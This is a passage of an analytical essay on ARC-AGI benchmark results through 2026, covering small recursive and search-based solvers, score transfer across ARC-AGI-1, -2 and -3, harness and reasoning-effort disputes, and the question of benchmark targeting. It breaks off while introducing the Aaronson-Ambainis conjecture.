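Since 2024, researchers have achieved respectable ARC scores with networks thousands of times smaller than a leading language model, and with programs that use no neural network. If a solver can do ARC puzzles without a large model or a large body of text, success on them can't show that abstraction comes from scale. Liao and Gu (2025) draw this conclusion from their own solver in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, presenting it as a challenge to the assumption that intelligence requires massive pretraining.

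An early example is Jack Cole's model, which scored 35% on ARC-AGI-1 with only 240 million parameters. In a 2024 interview with Chollet, Patel took this score as a sign that language models were already on the same spectrum as people. Chollet credited almost all of the score to test-time training, which updates a model's weights on the examples given in each test task. But the model had also practised on generated ARC puzzles, so its score doesn't show what adaptation can do alone. Later solvers used much less data.

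### The Tiny Recursive Model

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, describes the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a network with two layers and 7 million parameters. It scored 44.6% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on those of ARC-AGI-2. The network works with an input grid x, a current answer y and a hidden state z, which holds intermediate work:

1. It updates z six times, each time using x, y and the previous z.
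2. It updates y once, using the new z.
3. It goes through steps 1 and 2 three times. This makes 21 passes through two layers, equivalent to a network 42 layers deep.
4. In training, a program compares y with the correct grid and adjusts the weights. The network then starts again from its current y and z, up to 16 times.

TRM can therefore revise any cell of an earlier answer. However, it never receives a task's example pairs together with the new input. Its training data includes the evaluation tasks' example pairs, but not their test answers, and each task has a learned code of 512 numbers. Training adjusts the code and the network's weights together until the network turns each example input into the right output. At test time, the network receives the new input and the code, so the code has to represent the task's rule.

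Jolicoeur-Martineau also made 1,000 rotated, reflected, shifted or recoloured versions of each of 960 tasks. Each version has its own learned code, and a vote across the versions decides the answer. If every task has all 1,000 versions, the codes add up to nearly 500 million numbers, which the figure of 7 million for the network's size evidently leaves out.

Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested a public copy of TRM that scored 40%. When they replaced the code trained for each puzzle with a blank or random one, it scored 0%. The code is TRM's only source of information about the puzzle's rule, so removing it is like hiding the examples from a person. The more serious limitation is that TRM can't attempt a new puzzle until someone has trained a code for it. The 40% score also depended on voting across multiple versions of each task.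 With a single version, TRM scored 29.25%.

It is doubtful that recursive depth compensates for TRM's small number of parameters on ARC, although the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) interprets TRM as evidence that it can. Roye-Azar and colleagues found that TRM reached 38.25% after its first recursion step and that the remaining steps added only about two points. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports about the same scores as TRM, 44% and 7%, from a small transformer that writes its answer token by token and was trained from scratch in an hour and a half.

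### What drove the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

TRM is a simplification of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the Singapore laboratory Sapient published in June 2025. HRM has 27 million parameters and two modules, a slow one for planning and a fast one for details. Sapient credited this brain-inspired design for the model's score of 41% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* changed one part of the system at a time to find out which parts mattered.

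| Change | Effect on the public ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|
| An ordinary transformer of the same size instead of the two modules | within about 5 points of HRM |
| One round of revising the answer instead of none | 13 points higher |
| Training only on the evaluation tasks' own examples, without 560 other tasks | 31% instead of 41% |
| 30 altered versions of each task instead of 1,000 | within 4% of the best result |

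HRM's architecture contributed little to its score compared with the loop in which it revises its answer, which helped mainly during training. A model trained with the loop scored over 15 points higher than one trained without it, even when it answered in a single pass. ARC Prize concluded that HRM is essentially a form of test-time training without pretraining, in which gradient descent on a task's examples encodes a program for that task in the weights.

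ARC Prize also described the benefit of practice on other puzzles as limited, but its numbers only partly support this. Even in the 31% run, HRM trained on 400 evaluation tasks together, so training on one task could improve its results on another. ARC Prize guessed that training on each task alone would give about 21%, but didn't have time to test this. If that guess is right, practice on other puzzles accounts for about half of HRM's 41% score.

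On the semi-private tasks, HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize considered the 32% a genuine result for such a small model but did not consider the 2% meaningful progress. Most small solvers have only public scores, so some of their results may also be higher than they would be on semi-private tasks.

### CompressARC and the shortest description

CompressARC, Liao and Gu's solver, removes the other puzzles altogether. It has 76,000 parameters, starts from random weights for every puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone. It applies the minimum description length principle from earlier in four steps:

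1. The solver draws a set of random numbers, z, from a distribution that it can adjust.
2. A network turns z into a guess at every grid in the puzzle, including the missing output.
3. The solver adds up two costs in bits. One is the information in z, measured by how far its distribution has moved from pure noise. The other is the information needed to correct the guesses for the known grids. The missing grid costs nothing.
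4. Gradient descent adjusts z's distribution and the weights to reduce the total. After 2,000 steps, or about 20 minutes, the guess for the missing grid is the answer.

A rule that all the examples share has to be stored only once, which takes fewer bits than storing every cell separately in z. The shortest description of the known grids should therefore also fill in the missing one correctly. The method only approximates the shortest description, because its bit count leaves out the network's weights, which would take up more space than the puzzle even at one bit each.

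In one of Liao and Gu's example puzzles, light blue lines divide a grid into boxes, and the colour of each side box depends on its direction from the centre. CompressARC had copied the lines after 50 steps and was putting the right colours in the side boxes after 350. When Liao and Gu examined z, they found the positions of the lines and a table matching four colours to four directions. Almost everything else in z had fallen to zero. A person would state the rule in much the same way, so at least in this puzzle, CompressARC showed abstraction without scale by finding a general rule from a few examples and applying it to a new case.

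CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation tasks on ARC-AGI-1. Chollet and colleagues give its score on ARC-AGI-2 as 4%.

Liao and Gu evidently built into CompressARC much of the knowledge that a language model would get from pretraining. The network treats rotations, reflections and changes of colour as equivalent from the start, and it has ready-made operations for shifting a pattern by one cell and carrying a value along a line. They call the architecture "heavily engineered" and used the public training puzzles to guide their design. For comparison, they trained a standard image network on one puzzle at a time, and it solved 0.75% of them. That network also lacked the compression objective, so its low score doesn't show how much CompressARC's built-in structure contributed.

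### Trying every short program

Brute-force enumeration searches for a program that solves the task, without any learning. A programmer writes a list of basic operations, such as "rotate the grid", "keep the largest object" or "fill enclosed areas". A computer tries every combination of them on the example pairs, starting with the shortest. If a program produces the correct output for every pair, the computer applies it to the new input. With 100 operations there are 10,000 programs of two steps and 100 million of four, so the search soon becomes too large.

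Liao and Gu list a score of 40% for one such search on the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and ARC Prize has estimated that brute force can solve half the benchmark or more. These results are evidence about ARC-AGI-1 as much as about the method, because they mean that many of its rules are short once someone has chosen suitable operations. In the joining puzzle, an operation that draws a line between two cells makes the rule almost a single step. Without it, the program would have to find both cells, compare their positions and fill in the cells between them.

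More sophisticated search still helps somewhat on harder puzzles. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes AlexNot, a 2026 solver that has no neural network and searches for programs that compress the examples. AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, using about 30 seconds of processor time per task.

### How well the proponents' replies hold up

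Scaling proponents can correctly reply that these solvers handle only one format. A trained TRM or HRM is even more restricted, because it works only on the tasks in its training data. The same designs can learn Sudoku or mazes, but each type of puzzle needs a separate network. By contrast, a language model can attempt an ARC puzzle in the middle of an unrelated conversation.

Another reply, also true, is that small solvers depend on ARC data or hand-chosen building blocks. But this is a weak defence of general models, which have had plenty of ARC data too. OpenAI trained the o3 preview on 300 of the tasks, and Gemini 3 used the colour codes without being given them. Outsiders can at least inspect the small solvers' training data.

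The strongest reply in 2025 was that small solvers collapse on ARC-AGI-2. Newer versions have improved since then. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda replaced TRM's two states with one in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026). *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) describes another recursive network. In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026), Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues built a recursive network of 13.6 million parameters with more stable updates to its hidden state.

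| Solver | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 20% | 4% |
| TRM | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Glass and colleagues | 50.0% | 8.3% |
| *Universal Reasoning Model* | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| Shakhvalieva and colleagues | 59.5% | 11.7% |

VARC, the vision transformer described earlier, fits the same pattern. The 16.0% may be too high, since Shakhvalieva and colleagues got 7.5% when they retrained a two-layer version of that network. They also trained an ordinary network without recursion, which scored 33.5% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 1.7% on ARC-AGI-2.

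General models also scored much lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. In Jolicoeur-Martineau's comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 37.0% to 4.9% and o3-mini from 34.5% to 3.0%, and TRM did better than both on each benchmark. But by November 2026, ARC Prize listed a general model at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, far above any solver in the table.

Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports a December result in which a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. That is close to the 37.6% that ARC Prize (2025) gave for the best commercial model it had verified a year earlier. Faisal doesn't describe the training data, which matters because a small model trained from scratch can still learn from puzzles that a large model generated.

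The contest's winner scored 91.25% on the private tasks with software that runs offline, so a score that high probably doesn't require an enormous model at test time. It may still require pretraining. According to Chollet and colleagues, the winners in 2024 and 2025 retrained the weights of pretrained models on each new task, and Faisal doesn't say whether the 2026 winner did the same.

### Several routes to the same score

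Small solvers refute the strong claim that only scale and reasoning training can solve these puzzles, and they make it harder to infer a model's abilities from its score. They are still compatible with the scaling view, since scale and reasoning training could be enough to produce abstraction even if other methods can produce it too.

How much these small solvers weaken the evidence from ARC depends on the score. The released o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 at medium effort, about the same as a recursive network with a few million parameters and not far above a search through short programs. A score in that range is weak evidence of how a solver works or what else it can do. No solver trained from scratch is known to have come near 98.5%, so the highest scores are better evidence that general models have something the small solvers lack, though part of that could be familiarity with ARC.

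The successful methods all use a task's examples to find or correct a solution for that task, whether by adjusting weights, testing programs or revising a chain of thought. This supports Chollet's view that ARC requires adaptation to each task. It also fits the weak version of the scaling view, in which reasoning training supplies the adaptation, but it means that pretraining explains less of the success.

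Every solver also needs prior knowledge about grids and objects. CompressARC and brute-force search got it from their designers, and TRM got it largely from ARC puzzles. General models learned much of it in training that also taught them to write software and prove theorems. Proponents can reasonably count that breadth in favour of scale, but they need evidence from tasks other than ARC, because ARC gives narrow and general solvers the same credit for a correct grid.

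## Whether the skill carried over to ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

If reasoning training gives a model a general ability to adapt, that ability should carry over to a new test. ARC Prize changed its test in March 2025 and again in March 2026. Both times, the best models scored close to zero at first, but scores then recovered, much faster the second time.

### ARC-AGI-2 as a longer version of the same test

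ARC-AGI-2 keeps the coloured grids, but a solver usually has to apply several rules in sequence. The released o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 at medium effort, but no more than 3% on ARC-AGI-2 when ARC Prize tested it in April 2025. In December 2025, ARC Prize reported a score of 37.6% for the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Fable 5 reached 89.2% in June 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra 95.8% in November.

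The drop from 53% to 3% looks like a skill that failed to transfer, but longer tasks could cause most of it. Suppose an ARC-AGI-2 task is like five ARC-AGI-1 tasks in a row, and a solver has to get all five right. A model that solves one such task 53% of the time would then solve 0.53⁵, or about 4%. The same sum works surprisingly well for the models on ARC Prize's list from June to November 2026:

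| Model | ARC-AGI-1 score | Its fifth power | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam 1.0 | 74.0% | 22% | 23.5% |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 84.5% | 43% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90.7% | 61% | 59.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 75% | 72.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 84% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 88% | 90.4% |

All but two of the models with scores on both tests come within nine points of the prediction. The exceptions are Kimi K3, 15 points below it, and Grok 4.6, 16 points above. This is only a rough regularity, because the exponent of five was chosen to fit the scores and the prediction assumes that steps are independent, which real steps aren't. Still, it suggests that the two tests measure much the same thing at different lengths. We can't tell from this what they measure, because practice on ARC-style puzzles would also raise both scores.

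Scores on ARC-AGI-2 depended partly on the software around the model. The company Poetiq put Gemini 3 Pro in a refinement loop, in which the model proposes a solution, checks it and revises it. The score rose from 31% to 54%, and the cost per task rose from $0.81 to about $30. On ARC-AGI-3, this kind of software became the main subject of dispute.

### Games without instructions

An ARC-AGI-3 player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and chooses one action at a time. Depending on the game, the action may be one of five keys, an undo, or a click on a cell. The grid may change after each action, but it stays still while the player thinks. The player gets no explanation of what the keys do or how to win. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player should have learned from the earlier ones.

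The designers left out numbers, letters, pictures of real objects, and conventions such as green for "go". *ARC-AGI-3* also describes a practical test of novelty, in which two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions put together. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

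The designers kept a game only if at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it finished every level. The Foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person solves them all.

### How the score counts actions

The score depends on how many actions a player needs on first meeting a game, including those spent finding out how it works. Reasoning doesn't count, however long it takes. For each level, the human baseline h is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A model that completes the level in a actions scores

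min(1.15, h/a)².

If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25% and a model that takes 100 would score 1%. (The paper also says that a level can't score more than 115%, whereas the formula as printed would allow 132%.) A game's score is the average over its levels, weighted so that level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In a game with five levels, this gives:

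| What the model does | Score for the game |
|---|---|
| Finishes level 1 at the human pace, then gets stuck | 7% |
| Finishes levels 1 to 3 at the human pace, then gets stuck | 40% |
| Finishes all five levels with twice as many actions | 25% |
| Finishes all five levels with four times as many actions | 6% |

A score of 6% or 7% can therefore come from a model that never gets past the tutorial or from one that finishes the whole game slowly. ARC Prize stops a run when it has used five times the human median on a level, so a model that needs more than that fails the level. This scoring, like the all-or-nothing marking of grids, can make steady progress look sudden.

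Models rarely seem to master a game slowly. ARC Prize had expected them to need far more exploration than people, even in games the models solved. Instead, its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. The score therefore mostly measures how many games a model comes to understand, and how much of each.

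### How models failed in spring 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. A model that finished only the first level of every five-level game at the human pace would score 7%, so these models usually failed even the tutorial levels or completed them very inefficiently. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had scored above 90% on ARC-AGI-1 three months earlier, so what models had learned from static puzzles didn't carry over to the games by itself.

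ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines why the next two models, GPT-5.5 (0.43%) and Opus 4.7 (0.18%), did no better. ARC Prize reviewed 160 of their runs on the public games. Coding agents compared the models' reasoning with a written solution, and people checked the findings.

The most common failure was to identify what an action did without working out its purpose. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to reproduce a picture. By its fourth action, Opus had identified the key that turned the bucket, and by its sixth it had seen another key dip it. It never worked out that it had to combine the two actions to reproduce the picture, and it scored zero.

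The models' knowledge of existing games also misled them. They mistook new games for Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong and others, then wasted actions testing rules from those games. GPT-5.5 played a game about combining keys as if it were Breakout.

Completing a level could mislead a model about how the game worked. In ka59, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The first level could be completed despite this mistake. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus kept clicking on targets to "fill" them and never recovered.

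ARC Prize describes the difference between Opus and GPT-5.5 in terms of compression. Opus quickly reduced its observations to a short theory, but often the wrong one. GPT-5.5 produced more hypotheses, including the right ones, but didn't settle on any. In a game built around mirrored movement, it identified the mirror effect and then went back to considering Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

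GPT-5.5's failure may have had a simpler cause. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* later pointed out that the test software discarded a model's private reasoning after every action. Without its reasons for rejecting a theory, such as that the game is Tetris, a model is likely to consider it again. This explanation is less convincing for Opus, because it held on to its wrong theories. ARC Prize also had to use a special mode to get GPT-5.5 to describe its reasoning, so those descriptions don't come from the runs behind the official score.

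### Astra's notes and its economy with actions

Scores then rose rapidly. The table shows 2026 results under ARC Prize's common setup and under settings OpenAI recommends for its own models.

| Month | Model | Common setup | OpenAI's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3%, according to OpenAI |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
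| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra differs most clearly from the spring models in its notes. It invented a compact notation for each game and used it to record where things were, what the controls did and which steps came next. GPT-5.5 couldn't manage this kind of compression, and Opus 4.7 got it wrong. In a game with mechanisms that extend and retract, one of GPT-6 Astra's plans read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colours. Other notes matched each operation to the coordinates of its control.

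When ARC Prize let Astra run code, Astra wrote tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes and later added one for combat, one for moving patrols, and one that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. People in the human tests had no such tools, so ARC Prize attributes the result to the model and its software together.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, took the notation as vindication. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he also calls the robustness of this ability the key question and says that nobody knows the answer. Proponents of the weak version can accept that the notation vindicates Marcus without changing their own view. Astra wrote its symbols as ordinary text in its own notes, much as o3 wrote its "programs" in English, and nothing so far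 suggests that OpenAI added a separate symbolic component. However, as Marcus complains, OpenAI has published too little about the model to rule one out.

With OpenAI's settings, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. By the benchmark's measure, it learned new games from less experience than people need. How much practice a system needs to acquire a skill is an important part of Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence.

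The comparison is somewhat uneven. ARC Prize paid people $5 for each game they finished and nothing extra for using fewer moves, so they had little reason to avoid pressing keys just to see what happened. Astra could think for any length of time before each move without lowering its score. Its cheapest run with OpenAI's settings cost about $315 a game, while ARC Prize paid people less than $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. On the other hand, the human median includes only people who completed the level, which makes it a harder standard than the median of everyone who tried.

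### What each harness keeps

A harness is the software that presents a game to a model, passes the model's actions to the game, and controls what the model can carry forward between steps. The two columns of the last table differ only in the harness, which changed Astra's score by 37 points.

A reasoning model writes a private chain of thought before its visible reply. In March 2026, ARC Prize told each model that its entire reply would carry over to the next turn, but the chain of thought was not carried over. OpenAI found a second problem, which it calls rolling truncation. When the record of a game became too long, the software cut off the oldest part. That happens quickly because each frame has 4,096 cells. If each cell and separator takes one token, a hundred frames come to about 800,000 tokens.

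The two harnesses that ARC Prize used for Astra handle memory differently:

- The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. The model decides what to write in its visible notes, and those notes carry forward.
- The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own features for managing long conversations. For Astra, it keeps the private reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the conversation becomes too long, it compacts it into a shorter version.

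Neither one contains any information about the games.

In July, after Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI replied that GPT-5.6 Sol reached 38.3% when it kept its reasoning and compacted its history. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Claude's already had. If so, the official scores of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 weren't a fair comparison either.

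OpenAI's 38.3% and the 7.8% may come from different sets of games. OpenAI's title says the scores tripled, but 38.3% is almost five times 7.8%. In a forum thread about Astra's launch, the commenter intenex quotes a note from the ARC-AGI-3 scorecard that gives an estimate of about 30% for Sol with the newer harness, which would be roughly level with Opus 5.

Chollet responded by ruling out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepting general settings "available to all API users". He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies made comparisons harder, but thought this was fine if everyone reported the settings and the cost. In September, ARC Prize began publishing both results.

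### Which score measures the model

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to how the 99.9% score spread. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, put the score in a table next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with a footnote about the harness. TNW admits that its first report repeated the comparison without that caveat. When both models are tested with the same setup, the gain is still enormous for two months, from 7.8% to 62.7% with the Standard harness and from somewhere between 30% and 38% to 99.9% with OpenAI's settings.

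TNW's headline overstates the case, though. A harness that only preserves what a model has already seen and thought can't work out the rules of a game. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two settings and still failed most of the benchmark, so the difference between Sol and Astra under those conditions has to come from the model.

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that it provides all the information needed to solve each game, and that a future AGI should manage with it. A capable agent that knows it will forget its reasoning should write down what it needs. The common interface also allows comparison between companies.

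The argument for the Provider Adapter is that making a model forget its earlier reasoning is artificial. OpenAI trains its models to keep that reasoning, and customers use them that way. The human players kept their train of thought from one key press to the next, so a comparison with people is fairer when the model does too. ARC Prize evidently gave this argument some weight, since it used the Provider Adapter runs for its statement about Astra and the median person.

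The earlier argument about presentation applies here too, except that the handicap is now in the model's memory rather than in strings of digits. Whether to remove it again depends on what the test is for. Removing it makes sense if the test is meant to measure whether a model can discover the rules of a strange game, but not if it is meant to measure whether the model can organise its own memory without help. Astra still had a real weakness in organising its memory in September.

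The memory case is better for proponents in one respect, because keeping a model's own reasoning adds nothing that the model didn't produce, whereas giving GPT-4 a list of objects solved part of the puzzle for it. ARC Prize found that, on runs that succeeded with both harnesses, Astra used about half the tokens and was 3.7 times faster with the Provider Adapter than with the Standard harness. The difference suggests how much work Astra had to repeat with the Standard harness.

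The April paper had argued that neither the models' perception of the frames nor the interface limited their performance. Its evidence was a harness from Duke University with which Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another, which shows that the harness did not help on every game. But the harness worked by letting the model write Python to search its own history, so the first result is, if anything, evidence that memory was a limit. Banwait's experiment with images and numbers, described earlier, also casts doubt on the claim about perception.

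The paper predicted that the best general ideas from outside harnesses would end up inside commercial models, as happened with chain of thought, which began as a way of prompting GPT-3. If we now count chain of thought as part of the model, it is hard to see why we should never count compaction.

### The score with reasoning effort set to "none"

ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort:

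| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Each of the 55 games is worth 1.8 points, so the scores in the right-hand column differ by less than two games. The score with no reasoning effort is strikingly high, at 96.7%. Taken at face value, it would mean that a model can work out unfamiliar games without a chain of thought. That would strongly support the strong version of the scaling view and count against the Foundation's account, in which reasoning at test time was the key innovation.

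The model could have reasoned outside its private chain of thought, which would also explain the result. The reasoning effort setting limits what the model writes privately before it replies, but the model can still write in the reply. A game also takes many turns, and on each one the model can compute something, see the result and revise its idea, so its actions and notes can serve as a chain of thought. With the Provider Adapter, the run without reasoning effort cost $23,457, more than any other, which suggests that the model wasn't answering immediately. Astra was also trained with extensive reinforcement learning, so the result can't isolate the effect of pretraining.

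In the left-hand column, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort. One possible reason is that a model without private reasoning has to put its thoughts in the visible reply, which the Standard harness preserves. At low effort, it would put some of them in its private reasoning, where they would be lost. At high effort, it could reason long enough to work everything out again on each turn.

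If that is right, preserved reasoning can't have raised the "none" run from 35.2% to 96.7%, since the model would have had little or no private reasoning to preserve. Most of the gain would come from keeping a usable history of the game. A run with only one of the two features switched on would settle the question, but ARC Prize hasn't published one.

### Familiarity with the format and knowledge of the domain

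Critics can accept all these scores and still doubt that they reflect a general skill. Their best evidence comes from the static puzzles, where Gemini 3 used ARC's colour code unprompted. ARC Prize takes this as a strong sign that the model's training data included a lot of ARC material.

The colour code has been public since 2019, and a model could have learned it from a few web pages. Knowledge of the code therefore proves that a model was exposed to ARC, but not that it had the kind of training that would make the puzzles easy. The Foundation has described how such training could work. A developer would ask a model to invent and solve new puzzles, check the solutions automatically, train on the successful reasoning, and repeat the process. After millions of puzzles, most hidden tasks would resemble something the model had practised. Smaller efforts show that the idea works. The Nvidia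 team that won the 2025 contest used artificial puzzles and test-time training to get 24% on ARC-AGI-2 from a model with only 4 billion parameters.

In December 2025, ARC Prize said it couldn't tell whether the leading companies had done this on purpose. By February 2026, Chollet seemed to think they had. In a post that a commenter copied into the forum thread, he wrote that scores on ARC-AGI-3 would rise fast if big labs targeted it directly "like they did for ARC-2".

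ARC Prize's broader objection is that reasoning models do well only when the base model already knows enough about the subject and there is a way to check answers in it.

ARC-AGI-3 tests the first condition better than the static puzzles do. The games have no cultural content, the private ones differ from the public ones, and in the spring the models' knowledge of existing games often hindered them. Astra's results therefore suggest that the knowledge a model needs can be very general, perhaps only that objects can move, collide and open other objects. If the required "coverage" is that broad, it begins to resemble the core knowledge that people also need.

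We can learn much less from the games about the second condition, because they satisfy it. Completing a level confirms that the player has done something right, and the same action in the same state always has the same effect. ARC Prize mentions these fixed rules and definite goals when it warns against overinterpreting the score.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company trained Astra on games made to resemble ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI states in a footnote that the two changed settings "do not specifically target" the benchmark, but this does not cover the training data. Models that write software well can produce simple games in large numbers, and six months is long enough to train on them. The semi-private games had also passed through OpenAI's servers when ARC Prize tested earlier models. ARC Prize accepts this as a small risk of leakage, and there is no evidence that anyone exploited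 it.

Practice on similar games would help a model explore systematically, keep good notes and avoid jumping to conclusions. It wouldn't reveal the rules of a private game, so Astra still had to discover those. The line between targeting the benchmark and training a general skill is also unclear. A company that trains a model on thousands of varied games to improve its exploration is doing what Amodei recommends, which is to broaden reinforcement learning until the skill generalizes. Sutskever would be more likely to see the same training as fixing one more specific weakness.

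### One ability or several

On the first two tests, the models line up almost perfectly. The third breaks the pattern, as these results from ARC Prize show:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury 3 Preview | 88.5% | 61.8% | 0.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 90.2% | 61.4% | 10.1% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
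| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.5% | 89.2% | 35.0% |

Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 score about the same on the static puzzles, but Sonnet scores 28 times as high on the ARC-AGI-3 games. If all three tests depended on a single ability to find rules, we wouldn't expect two models that match on the puzzles to differ so much on the games.

Some of the gap may come from how the test is scored and run. The scoring gives very little for the early levels, so a model can improve a lot before its score moves. The harness also affects the score, and a small company may not offer the memory features that OpenAI does. GPT-5.6 Sol looked just as uneven in July, with 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, until OpenAI changed two settings.

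But such things probably do not explain a difference of 70 points. A player of these games has to decide what to try, remember what happened dozens of moves ago and give up a theory that has stopped working. Static puzzles require little of this because they show all the evidence from the start. A developer could raise a small model's scores on them by training it on artificial puzzles or a stronger model's solutions, without teaching it to explore.

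Scores on the two benchmarks are related. Among the models on the list between June and November 2026, those below 80% on ARC-AGI-2 all scored about 10% or lower on ARC-AGI-3, while those above 80% ranged from 2.6% to 100%. Finding rules in static grids seems to be necessary for the games, or at least to come earlier, but it isn't enough.

This pattern is a problem for the claim that reasoning training produces one general skill that carries over to new tasks. It is less of a problem for the weak version of the scaling view as a forecast. Exploration may be a separate ability, but the leading models acquired it within months, apparently by the same methods. If only the training methods are general, however, somebody still has to notice each gap and train for it, and models will do very badly at first on each new kind of task.

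### What Chollet and Knoop said after Astra

In the abstract of the talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) wrote that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". At the end of that year, ARC Prize expected its new games to require new ideas. By February 2026, Chollet was predicting that models would saturate ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, depending on how much AI companies targeted it.

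After Astra, he wrote that the progress had come "about 2x faster than I anticipated" and that its speed would surprise a lot of people. His words are taken from a copy in the forum thread, and Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) quotes the same estimate. The magazine adds that he brought forward his forecast for artificial general intelligence, but the copied passage covers only the benchmark and the pace of progress. His original prediction came with a condition, so an early result could mean that models are learning to generalize faster than he thought, or that OpenAI targeted the test more than he assumed.

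Knoop was more cautious, writing that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize called Astra a step change and meaningful progress towards generalization, but repeated its statement from the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

Chollet had offered a different criterion in December 2024, writing that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. The tasks in ARC-AGI-3 fit that description for about six months. ARC Prize is considering open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement (an AI system improving itself) for its next benchmarks, and neither is easy for ordinary people.

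## New problems in mathematics and research

An open problem is a cleaner test of novelty than a benchmark, because its solution can't already be in the training data. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved many open problems in mathematics, some decades old. That same year, models did badly at inventing a training method and at answering open-ended research questions. The successes are hard to explain if language models lack a separate faculty for novelty, but if they have one, the failures need another explanation.

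### What Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is a good case because specialists have read the proof and traced where its parts came from. Most large quantum speedups exploit a rare pattern in the input, such as a hidden repetition. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis asked whether a quantum computer could also answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer. They showed that it can't if a certain statement about polynomials is true.

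Take a polynomial p of degree d in n bits, whose value always lies between 0 and 1. The influence of bit i is the average squared change in p when that bit flips:

Infᵢ(p) = average over all x of (p(x) − p(x with bit i flipped))²

The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced the proof in November. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives the polynomial 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃ as an example. Flipping bit 4 always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping bit 1 changes the value by 0.2, but only when bit 2 is 1, so its influence is 0.02.

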